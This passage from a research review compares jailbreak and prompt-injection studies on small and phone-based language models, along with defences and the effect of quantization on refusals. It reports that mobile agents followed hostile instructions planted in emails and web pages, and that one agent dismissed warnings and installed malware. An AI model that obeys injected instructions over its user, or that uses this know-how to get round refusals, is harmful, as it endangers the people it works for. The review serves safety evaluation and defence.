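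Some of these weaknesses appear in both studies. Wang and colleagues also found GCG weak against MiniCPM3 4B (8.6%) and much stronger against Qwen2.5 3B (54.3%). But the two studies' results for Llama 3.2 1B differ widely. GCG's success rate against it was 2% in one study and 42.9% in the other. Even for plain requests, its ASR was 2.0% in Yi and colleagues' tests and 21.4% in Wang and colleagues'. The studies used different judges, and Wang and colleagues' questions include topics that company policies restrict but a model may reasonably treat as ordinary, such as financial advice and lobbying.

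In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in a much larger set of 121 models. On average, a model's best and worst results across types of jailbreak were 47 points apart, the widest gap in any of the nine areas they tested. A tester who tries only one kind of jailbreak therefore learns little about how well the model resists the others.

Some weak models seem to get safer under attack because their answers often stop making sense. TinyLlama complied with 63.8% of Yi and colleagues' plain requests, but with only 8.9% of those disguised by ArtPrompt and 20.0% of the translated ones. When Yi and colleagues read the answers, they found few proper refusals. The model often produced meaningless phrases unrelated to the request, which the judge labelled harmless. Wang and colleagues checked for this by having another model rate how relevant each answer was to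 the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best gave the least relevant answers. MobiLlama 0.5B's 1.4% under Crescendo is an example, since the model probably lost track of the conversation.

This protection disappears when a more capable model replaces the weak one. Testing the weak model with harmless requests in the same disguise would reveal that the protection comes from weakness, because the model would fail on those too.

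### Size or safety training?

Small models could be less safe because they may lack the capacity to recognise disguised harm or may have received less safety training. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety tends to improve with size, especially under jailbreaks, but their own figures show the opposite within two model families. The average jailbreak success rate rises from 34.3% to 41.9% to 50.4% as Qwen2.5 grows from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion weights, and from 7.4% to 23.5% between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2.

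Wang and colleagues compared model size with attack success rate (ASR) using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. For average ASR, ρ was +0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For SimpleAdaptive, ρ was +0.50, so larger models tended to be easier to jailbreak with this attack.

General competence may explain why the overall correlation is so weak, because a more capable model is better at recognising an obviously harmful request but also better at following an elaborate deception. Models with higher scores on the MMLU knowledge test complied less often with plain requests (ρ = −0.71) but more often under Crescendo (ρ = +0.54). From the 1.6-billion-weight StableLM model to the 12-billion-weight one, the ASR likewise fell from 75.7% to 18.6% for plain requests but rose from 80.0% to 94.3% for SimpleAdaptive.

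These correlations can't settle the matter, because the 59 models also differ in training data and in methods that their developers have not published. Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative, and they point to training:

- **Distillation** trains a small model on a larger model's answers. A 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average ASR of 28.9%. Two others of the same size, whose training included explicit reasoning about safety, had averages of 6.7% and 1.6%. These results need over-refusal rates beside them.
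- **Preference training** teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The version of MiniCPM 2B with an extra round of it complied with 45.7% of plain requests, compared with 18.6% for the version without. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and had too few examples of refusing. The effect is not universal, since H2O-Danube 1.8B did about equally badly on plain requests with and without the extra round.

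Distillation can also make a safe model less safe. In Yi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B complied with 5.9% of plain harmful requests, while a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 complied with 47.4%. Compression had smaller effects in Wang and colleagues' tests, where quantized versions of Qwen2.5 were slightly harder to jailbreak than the originals.

### Models released in 2026

Wang and colleagues' revised sample includes Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but none of the Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 models. Deniz and colleagues tested those. Their jailbreak score runs from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest) and combines three tests: hand-designed disguises, ciphers and PAIR.

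| Family | Jailbreak score by size |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (2026) | E2B 45.6, E4B 52.9, 26B 72.7, 31B 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 0.8B 54.5, 2B 62.8, 4B 98.6, 9B 98.8, 27B 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 53.5, 4B 49.2, 12B 49.7, 27B 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 1B 67.6, 3B 58.3, 8B 55.4, 70B 47.8 |

The Gemma models' resistance to jailbreaks has changed little since 2025. Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which matter most here because Gemini Nano 4 derives from them, score about the same as the small Gemma 3 models. Both score around 98 on the study's general safety tests, so a high score on those tests is still a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. These scores are for the open models, without AICore's filters.

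Qwen3.5 4B is small enough for a phone and almost completely resists the three attacks. It also answers more of the study's harmless test prompts than either small Gemma 4 model, so it isn't simply refusing everything. The 2025 results therefore no longer represent the best that a phone-sized model can do. However, the attacks are well known and at least one uses the public AdvBench requests, so Qwen3.5 4B's developers may have trained it against something very similar.

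Deniz and colleagues argue that safety improves quickly up to about 4 billion weights and slowly after that, when training matters more. They base this on an overall score that also covers areas such as factual accuracy and privacy. Only Qwen3.5 shows the same pattern in its jailbreak scores. Gemma 3's scores are nearly flat, Llama's fall with size, and Gemma 4's jump somewhere between E4B and 26B. Qwen3.5's rise from 62.8 to 98.6 also seems too abrupt to be explained by size alone, particularly as its general safety score fell from 96.3 to 85.2 at the same step. A difference in training or settings seems more likely.

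Maple and colleagues' results are less favourable to small models. They compared eight models' unsafe answers with and without a jailbreak. Unsafe answers rose by 7.57 points on average, but by about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies roughly no change on average for the five larger ones. The three smaller models were Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3n E4B and a 24-billion-weight model. Google used Gemma 3n E4B's architecture for nano-v3. The result for Qwen2.5 7B may be too high because the team also used that model to prepare the attacks.

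Another problem is that the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set as unsafe. Its error rate must be lower on the benchmark as a whole, since an error rate that high would push every measured rate of unsafe answers above 37.9%, and the overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge's true error rate in the comparison is therefore unknown.

Larger models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of models with 7 to 671 billion weights, reports that models trained to reason, such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much more robust. Advanced multi-turn and combined attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

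### Five defences

Wang and colleagues tried four defences that act on the prompt on all 59 models, and a fifth, which retrains the model, on three of the weakest.

| Defence | How it works | Where it helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity window | Blocks prompts that contain a stretch of very improbable text | Cut GCG to nearly zero | No effect on PAIR or PAP, which write natural prose |
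| Llama Guard 3 1B | A separate model classifies the prompt | Roughly halved the ASR of most attacks | Reduced SimpleAdaptive by only 2% |
| Retokenization | Splits the prompt's words into unusual pieces | Brought most attacks down to about 20% | Also garbles harmless requests |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a reminder to behave responsibly | Helped models that already had good safety training | Did little for the weakest models |
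| R2D2 | Retrains the model on jailbreaks | Cut the average ASR from 58% to 10% | Almost no effect on Crescendo |

The R2D2 result is more evidence that training matters more than size, because the three models became much safer without getting larger. But the protection was narrow. Wang and colleagues trained the models against SimpleAdaptive, and that attack's success rate fell to zero, while PAIR still worked 21% of the time. Retokenization often worked by making the request unintelligible. For example, one model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless but irrelevant answer.

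Yi and colleagues got much better results from a filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, which cut the ASR of GCG and DeepInception to 2% or less on the four models they tried. But they also used the same classifier to judge the answers, so if it missed a harmful request, it might also have missed the harm in the answer. With 8 billion weights, it is also larger than any of the models it was protecting.

### Hostile text and phone assistants

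Most studies of prompt injection on phones test agents, which are programs that read the screen and tap, type and switch apps for the user. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps running on emulators. The user's request was always harmless, but an email, web page, social post, stored file or tool result contained hostile instructions. The agents followed these instructions, at least in part, in 40.4% to 66.9% of the runs that counted.

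The attack success rate (ASR) counted only runs in which the agent reached the hostile text. Gemini 3 Pro failed to reach it in 12 of the 142 tasks, and MAI-UI-8B, the smallest model tested, failed in 53. Counting every task would give ASRs of 61.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 25.4% for MAI-UI-8B, making the small model look far safer than it is. Excluding the failed runs gives 66.9% and 40.4%. The remaining gap may still partly reflect differences in competence, because a weaker agent probably reaches the hostile text mainly in easier tasks and may then be unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

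A system prompt warning to distrust such content reduced the ASR of Qwen3.5-397B from 51.6% to 37.0%. Most of the improvement came from the agent giving up. The number of runs in which it resisted the attack but failed the user's task rose from 2 to 20, while safe completions rose only from 58 to 60.

In *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task to distinguish agents that resisted the attack from those that couldn't do the task. They ran more than 2,000 trials with eight agents, and fraudulent advertisements succeeded over 60% of the time against most of them. Mobile-Agent-E, one of the more capable agents, dismissed the operating system's warnings and installed malware in over 90% of attempts.

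These figures are weak evidence about on-device models, because most of the agents call models in the cloud. Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Chen and colleagues reached four of their six models over the internet and ran the other two, with 8 and 32 billion weights, on server GPUs.

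## Does quantization weaken a model's refusals?

Phones nearly always run a quantized version of a model, so a safety test of the full-precision version is useful only if quantization leaves the refusals intact. Rounding to 8 bits seems to weaken refusals very little. At 4 bits, a common level for downloaded models, the evidence conflicts. Kadadekar found 4-bit files that refused up to 68 points less often than the original models. But Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that attacks worked no more often at 4 bits for seven of nine models. The largest drops Kadadekar found shrink when a better judge scores the responses, and the software used to run the models may explain some of the rest. Still, a few of the files seem to have become much less safe, and their text quality did not reveal it.

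### Three routes to 4 bits

GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, supports several quantization levels, with names such as Q4_K_M and Q2_K. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight, though Q4_K_M files average about 4.85.

AWQ and GPTQ are two other methods that usually reduce weights to about 4 bits. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that most affect its output, then picks scales that reduce the rounding error in those weights. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the ones not yet rounded to compensate for the error. The sample text both methods use, called calibration data, is normally ordinary prose, so neither method does anything specific to preserve refusals.

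### Kadadekar's ten files

Kadadekar tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights in up to nine formats, for a total of 51 combinations, all with greedy decoding. Each refusal rate is based on up to 220 prompts, 100 of them plain requests from AdvBench and the rest from a jailbreak set. Kadadekar also measured text quality on harmless tasks such as summarising and coding, mainly with BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

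To find files that a developer would approve on quality alone, Kadadekar labelled a file a "hidden danger" if its quality had fallen by no more than 2 points but its refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points. Nine files met this definition, and a tenth just missed the quality limit. The last column of the table comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same experiments.

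| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals, phrase matching | Change in refusals, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | Not given |
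| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files are in the table. The other four also refused less, but two of them, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost so much text quality that a developer would have noticed.

GGUF files preserved refusals much better. According to the language-model judge, no refusal rate changed by more than 3 percentage points in Q4_K_M files or in files at 5 bits and above. The number of bits can't explain the difference. By phrase matching, Llama 3.2 1B refused 80.0% of the prompts as a Q3_K_S file with about 3.5 bits per weight, but only 31.8% as an AWQ file with about 4 bits.

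The refusal losses in Kadadekar's list of ten files are identical to the ones Banterhearts got by phrase matching, although Kadadekar's main judge was Gemma 3 12B. Phrase matching searched for about 15 stock expressions and missed many hedged refusals. Before any 4-bit rounding, Mistral 7B's refusal rate was 23.6% by phrase matching and 91.3% by the judge. Mistral's losses of 12 and 16 points are therefore changes in the small share of its refusals that matched the phrase list. They are also below 18.3 points, the smallest change that Banterhearts expected a test of this size to detect reliably.

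Measured by the judge, the drop in refusal rate is below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold for all three GGUF files in the table. Phrase matching can greatly undercount refusals. For a Q2_K file of Llama 3.2 1B that isn't in the table, it gave a refusal rate of 36.8%, while the judge gave 97.7%. The five AWQ and GPTQ files with judge figures still lose 22 to 44 points. Their losses may be larger, because Kadadekar's summary by format gives maximum changes under the judge of 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, and neither document explains the difference.

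### Nine models that mostly held

Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families, each as a 16-bit original, an 8-bit GPTQ version and a 4-bit AWQ version. They ran each version at six temperatures between 0 and 1, and a panel of six models judged the answers. The 161 configurations produced about 322,000 answers, or roughly 2,000 each.

The attack success rate stayed the same or fell at 4 bits for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of the nine before compression, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

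They found a larger problem in the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The runtime divides every token's score z by the temperature T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j

Suppose the model's first word can only be one that begins a refusal or one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal word scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of T = 1, the compliant word has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12%. At T = 0.5, it has a probability of 1.8%. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to T = 0, never picks it.

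A model can thus refuse every time in a greedy test and sometimes comply in an app that uses a higher temperature. Prasad and Pal measured this kind of instability with a decision flip rate. In its simplest form, such a rate is

decision flip rate = prompts whose repeated answers receive different verdicts ÷ all prompts

For vulnerable models it reached 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average ASR had changed only modestly. Both results are possible because if a model complies with a prompt 10% of the time, that prompt counts as only 10% in the average. But the chance that five answers to it include both compliance and refusal is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵, or 41%.

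By the same arithmetic, flip rates rise with the number of repeats, so they can be compared only between tests with the same number of repeats. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. These rates are lower than Prasad and Pal's maximum, but the two studies used different models, labels and numbers of attempts.

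Quantization and temperature could in principle make each other worse. Quantization might narrow the gap between the two first words, for example, and a high temperature would then exploit the narrower gap. Prasad and Pal tested for this with what they call a Compound Degradation Index. The standard way to measure such an interaction is

compound effect = rise in ASR from both changes together − (rise from quantization alone + rise from temperature alone)

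Prasad and Pal's index measures the compound effect of quantization and temperature by subtracting the sum of their separate effects on attack success rate from their joint effect. If quantization alone raised the rate by 5 points, temperature alone by 4, and both together by 6, the compound effect would be −3 points. The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the two changes together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. A tester can probably study them one at a time, but a single greedy run is not enough to describe a phone app that samples at a higher temperature.

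### When is a small change real?

Agnihotri and colleagues examined one model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. They gave it 300 prompts from each of four tests, each preceded by five worked examples, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge the answers. Besides AWQ, they tried a simpler 4-bit method that rounds the weights in groups without protecting the important ones.

| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
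|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench: harmful requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| DeceptionBench: deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
| InFoBench: explicit instructions followed | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| WildChat: ordinary user requests answered well | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |

Simple rounding raised compliance on both safety tests, by 4.33 points on SORRY-Bench and 11.00 on DeceptionBench. Another 300 prompts would have given somewhat different percentages, and the standard error of the difference estimates by how much:

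standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts. For SORRY-Bench this is

√[(0.1467 × 0.8533 + 0.19 × 0.81) ÷ 300] = 0.0305, or 3.05 points

The change is 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to +10.3 points. It could easily be chance. For DeceptionBench,

√[(0.4267 × 0.5733 + 0.5367 × 0.4633) ÷ 300] = 0.0406, or 4.06 points

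so the change is 2.7 standard errors and the interval runs from +3.1 to +18.9. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The table contains six safety comparisons, which gives chance more opportunities, but the DeceptionBench result remains significant at the 5% level after a correction for all six.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both versions of the model got the same prompts. Counting the prompts that flipped, where one version refused and the other fulfilled the request, would use the data better. On SORRY-Bench, fulfilled requests rose from 44 to 57, a net change of 13. That would be a clear change if 43 or fewer prompts flipped in total, but not if many more flipped in both directions. Agnihotri and colleagues' paper gives only the totals, not the number of flips.

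They also ran a larger comparison as the control for their suffix attack. Without the attack, the original complied with 35.92% of 426 SORRY-Bench prompts and the simple 4-bit version with 44.13%, as judged by the benchmark's own trained classifier. The 8.2-point difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, so it is probably real. The original's rate is much higher than in the smaller comparison because the judge and setup differ. Simple 4-bit rounding therefore seems to weaken Qwen3-4B's refusals somewhat, while AWQ shows no sign of doing so on SORRY-Bench.

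Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that DeceptionBench moved more because its requests are subtler and sometimes morally grey. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) gives some support to the idea that borderline cases change first. For one of its two models, questions on which the original gave its preferred answer less than 70% probability made up 16.3% of the test but 90% of the answers that flipped in the Q4_K_M version. The other model's Q4_K_M version changed only 4 of the 19,233 answers to which the original gave at least 90% probability. These tests did not measure refusals, but a model that only narrowly refuses a request should be vulnerable in the same way.

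### Older models and calibration data

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) had already suggested that the number of bits mattered. 8-bit quantization preserved safety, while 4-bit quantization tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3. Model size mattered more in those tests. The smallest Qwen 2 was 23.2% less safe than the next size up.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Q-resafe*: every quantization method they tried made models less safe. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and varied the data that some methods use during compression, including a set of ten harmless conversations and a set of ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the ASR for Llama 2, which was 0.3% at full precision.

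| Method | 8-bit, harmless data | 4-bit, harmless data | 3-bit, harmless data | 2-bit, harmless data | 4-bit, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% | Not applicable |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% | 85.3% |

The loss of refusals in the last column may come from fine-tuning rather than quantization. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues used them, also fine-tune the model on the calibration data, and light fine-tuning can damage the refusals of a full-precision model too. The researchers compared the compressed versions with the untouched original, but to isolate the effect of quantization, they would have had to fine-tune the full-precision model on the same ten examples. Developers should check the data before using these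 methods, but they can infer little from this result about AWQ or GPTQ with ordinary calibration text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' headline figure for AWQ has a similar problem. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 42.4% for the 4-bit version of Llama 2, compared with 0.3% for the original. The higher figure comes from an attack that varies temperature and other sampling settings, and the lower one from a test without that attack. Under the same sampling settings, the full-precision model's ASR was already between 18.2% and 29.8%. When both versions were tested under the same settings, the 4-bit version's ASR was higher by 5 to 17 points for Llama 2, depending on the setting, and by 6 to 8 points for Gemma.

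Even that rise may not be due to rounding. Under the same attack, the 8-bit AWQ version of Llama 2 was only 1 to 3 points safer than the 4-bit version, and Gemma's two versions were within about half a point of each other. Rounding steps are about 16 times finer at 8 bits, so rounding should have done far less damage there. Some other difference between the original and compressed versions, perhaps in the software or prompt format, could have caused most of the rise.

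In the columns for harmless data, going from 4 to 3 bits raised the ASR by 9 to 25 points, more than going from 8 to 4 bits did for any of the methods. Phone makers do go below 4 bits, and Apple has a 2-bit model. LLM-QAT, which like Apple's method is a form of quantization-aware training, still had an ASR of 36.9% at 2 bits. Apple's training is far more extensive than ten conversations, so its model may not have a similar ASR, but the result is a reason to test it.

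### Why the studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from how refusals are scored, because quantized models often word their refusals in ways that a phrase list misses. In a separate test of how batch size affects answers, people checked the safety flips that phrase matching had detected and found that only about 27% were real, according to Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143*. The rest were the same refusal in other words. Replacing phrase matching with a language-model judge removes about a third of the measured loss for Llama 3.2 1B and half for Phi-2, but almost none for Llama 3.2 3B.

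**The software** could explain much of the rest. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files, including the smaller models' full-precision baselines, in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ files ran in other programs. A difference between an AWQ file and its baseline may therefore come from the rounding or from the change of program. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) shows that changing the program can have a large effect. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 4 to 25 points lower on safety at full precision in server software than as quantized GGUF files in Ollama. Banterhearts attributes this to the chat template, the standard text and markers that a program puts around the user's message.

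Kadadekar's quality scores also suggest that the software affected the results. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher than the original on BERTScore and 27.3 points higher on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer. Rounding should not make a model that much better. A different template or program seems a more natural explanation. Banterhearts suggests instead that the scores rose because the model wrote long harmful answers in place of short refusals, but Kadadekar measured quality on harmless tasks, where there should have been few refusals to replace. If the two effects simply add up, even a 25-point effect would not explain all of the loss for Llama 3.2 1B, but it could explain nearly all of the loss for Llama 3.2 3B.

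Banterhearts favors **the quantization method** as the explanation and advises developers never to use AWQ or GPTQ where safety is critical. The other results don't support such a general rule. Prasad and Pal's 4-bit versions were also AWQ, and most of them kept their refusals. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, AWQ lowered Qwen3-4B's compliance on SORRY-Bench by 3.7 points and raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's by 3.6. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) tests the idea on ordinary text and code. It uses the overall shift in a model's token probabilities after compression to predict how often the model's top choice of token will change. AWQ versions changed their top choice 1.003 times as often as predicted and GPTQ versions 0.996 times, so neither method seems to cause more changes than the overall shift implies.

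There is less evidence about 4-bit GPTQ than about AWQ. Prasad and Pal tested GPTQ only at 8 bits, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not test it. Most of the evidence that 4-bit GPTQ weakens refusals comes from six files that one project made.

**The particular files** may have been the cause. Kadadekar made one file for each combination of model and method, using two conversion tools with their default settings. One conversion, AWQ for Phi-2, failed because the tool did not support the model's structure. Another may have finished without an error but still produced a poor file. None of these studies made several AWQ or GPTQ files from the same model with different ordinary calibration texts, so it is unclear how much refusal rates vary from one conversion to the next.

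**Size and baseline safety** probably matter, but the pattern is less neat than Prasad and Pal's result suggests. Within Kadadekar's Llama and Qwen families, the smaller model lost more refusals than the larger one under both AWQ and GPTQ. Simple 4-bit rounding made many of Qwen3-1.7B's answers incoherent and cut its coding test score from 41.5% to 9.2%, but Qwen3-4B could still follow instructions. SmolLM3-3B fits the idea that weakly trained refusals break first. Llama 3.2 1B is a counterexample, since the judge counted all of its full-precision answers as refusals, yet its refusal rate fell 37 points under AWQ and 44 under GPTQ. Its refusals could still have been fragile at full precision, though, because a 100% refusal rate under greedy decoding doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

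**The prompts** affect the size of the change. For the same Qwen3-4B file, it was 4 points with one set of prompts and 11 with another. Kadadekar's refusal rates combine plain requests and jailbreaks, so they are also hard to compare with rates for plain requests alone.

Someone could easily test the software explanation by running the full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B in the same program with the same template, and having people label a sample of the answers. Kadadekar's whole project took about 150 hours of GPU time, so this one comparison would take little compute. If the full-precision model also refused far less in that program, quantization would not be the main cause.

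So far, 4-bit quantization seems not to destroy refusals in general, though it isn't always harmless. Several larger or well-trained models kept nearly all their refusals at 4 bits, and the Q4_K_M files that many people run on their own devices did well in Kadadekar's tests. The risk seems higher for very small models, models with weak safety training, and anything quantized below 4 bits. None of these factors is reliable enough to replace testing the exact file in the program that will run it.

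### Why text quality is not a safety test

Many developers check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar's main conclusion is that good quality scores can't justify skipping the safety test. This holds even if the software caused some of the lost refusals, because a developer who ran one of those files in the same program would have seen a good quality score despite the less safe behaviour.

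Kadadekar found that all 36 pairs of quality and safety measures rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. For example, Banterhearts reports a correlation between BERTScore and refusals of +0.94 across the versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and −0.69 across those of Phi-2. Each correlation is based on only seven or eight versions, so the exact values mean little, but a developer could not have predicted which pattern a new model would follow.

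Experiments that don't depend on Kadadekar's files also support the conclusion. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the intermediate results that a model stores for the conversation, but not its weights. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. They tested 11 models and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them.

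In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, whether a developer would have noticed a problem depended on which quality measure they used. Simple 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3-4B's compliance with deceptive requests by 11 points but lowered its InFoBench score by only 1 point. Its score on WildChat, which uses vaguer requests from real users, fell by 8.3 points. Multiple-choice tests can miss even a broad loss of ability. The same rounding left Qwen3-1.7B hardly able to write working code, yet its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 3 points.

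Kadadekar proposes a screen that takes less work and is based only on how a model words its refusals. It measures how often the most common opening appears, how varied the openings are and how long the refusals are, then compares these figures with the original model's. It flagged all ten files in the table and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45 versions, using refusal losses measured partly with a phrase list, which can misjudge answers with unfamiliar wording. The tester still has to collect answers to harmful prompts from both versions of the model, so the screen saves only the work of judging them.

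## Why does quantization change refusals, and can the change be exploited or repaired?

Quantization seems to leave a model able to tell most harmful requests from harmless ones, but it disturbs the scores that decide how a reply begins. If the model only narrowly favored refusing, a small disturbance can make it comply. This explanation fits much of the evidence, although attempts to identify the unsafe quantized models by examining their internals have mostly failed. Attackers can also exploit the difference between a model and its quantized version. Developers can repair much of the damage, but the repairs take extra memory or training.

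### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, has 1,536 of them per token. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in these activations can control whether a chat model refuses. To find it, researchers record the activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

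refusal direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

The result is an arrow in a space with 1,536 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, point the same way:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

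Kadadekar compared this direction in AWQ and GPTQ files with the direction in their 16-bit originals, 17 models in all. The cosine was above 0.97 in every quantized file, including those that had lost most of their refusals, and it did not separate the dangerous files from the others. If quantization weakened refusals by destroying this direction, the files that lost the most refusals should have had the lowest cosines. The comparison included no GGUF files.

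A cosine of 0.97 sounds like almost no change, but Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shows that the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts went into it. Even in one unchanged model, two estimates of the direction from different prompts will disagree slightly. Their expected cosine is about

1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ κ), where κ = nρ² ÷ d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of activations, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single activation. For Qwen2.5 1.5B with 256 prompts of each kind, ρ was about 61 at the layer where it was largest, which makes κ about 627 and the expected cosine 0.994. The expected cosine was as low as 0.978 at other layers.

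An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), reported a cosine of 0.996 for Llama 2 7B but didn't give the number of prompts. Varshney estimates that with 512 prompts of each kind, sampling noise alone would give a cosine between 0.992 and 0.997, so 0.996 can't show whether the direction survived.

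Varshney then compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with simulated 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The direction's cosine with the original was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647, or about 15 degrees, at 4 bits. Two estimates within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.9803. The gap between 0.9647 and 0.9803 is about three times the spread of that average across random splits of the prompts, so the direction had probably moved. Activity along it was also about 7% weaker, which a cosine can't detect because it ignores length. This was one small model with simple rounding, so the result does not contradict Kadadekar's for AWQ and GPTQ, but it suggests that there could be a real change even when the cosine is just above 0.97.

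### How a small shift can tip a close decision

Suppose a model refused whenever a request scored at least 9.8 along its refusal direction. Two requests produce arrows that point exactly along this direction, one of length 10 and the other of length 15. If quantization turns the direction so that its cosine with the original is 0.97, the first request scores 10 × 0.97 = 9.7 and the model complies. The second scores 14.55 and the model still refuses. The cosine is the same in both cases, so predicting which refusals will be lost also requires knowing how close each request was to the threshold.

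The scores can also drop while the direction doesn't change. In an artificial example, Varshney shifted every score by the same amount. This preserved their ranking but reduced the accuracy of a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%.

Real models have no single threshold of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the competition between possible first words of the reply, since a reply that opens with a refusal tends to remain one. The refusal's lead is its margin:

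margin = score of the best refusing word − score of the best complying word

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) treats quantization as random noise added to such margins. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a refusal with a margin of 0.5 has a 31% chance of flipping, while one with a margin of 3 has about a 0.1% chance. The noise raises margins as often as it lowers them, but a model that refuses most harmful requests usually has more narrow refusals than narrow compliances, so its refusal rate tends to fall.

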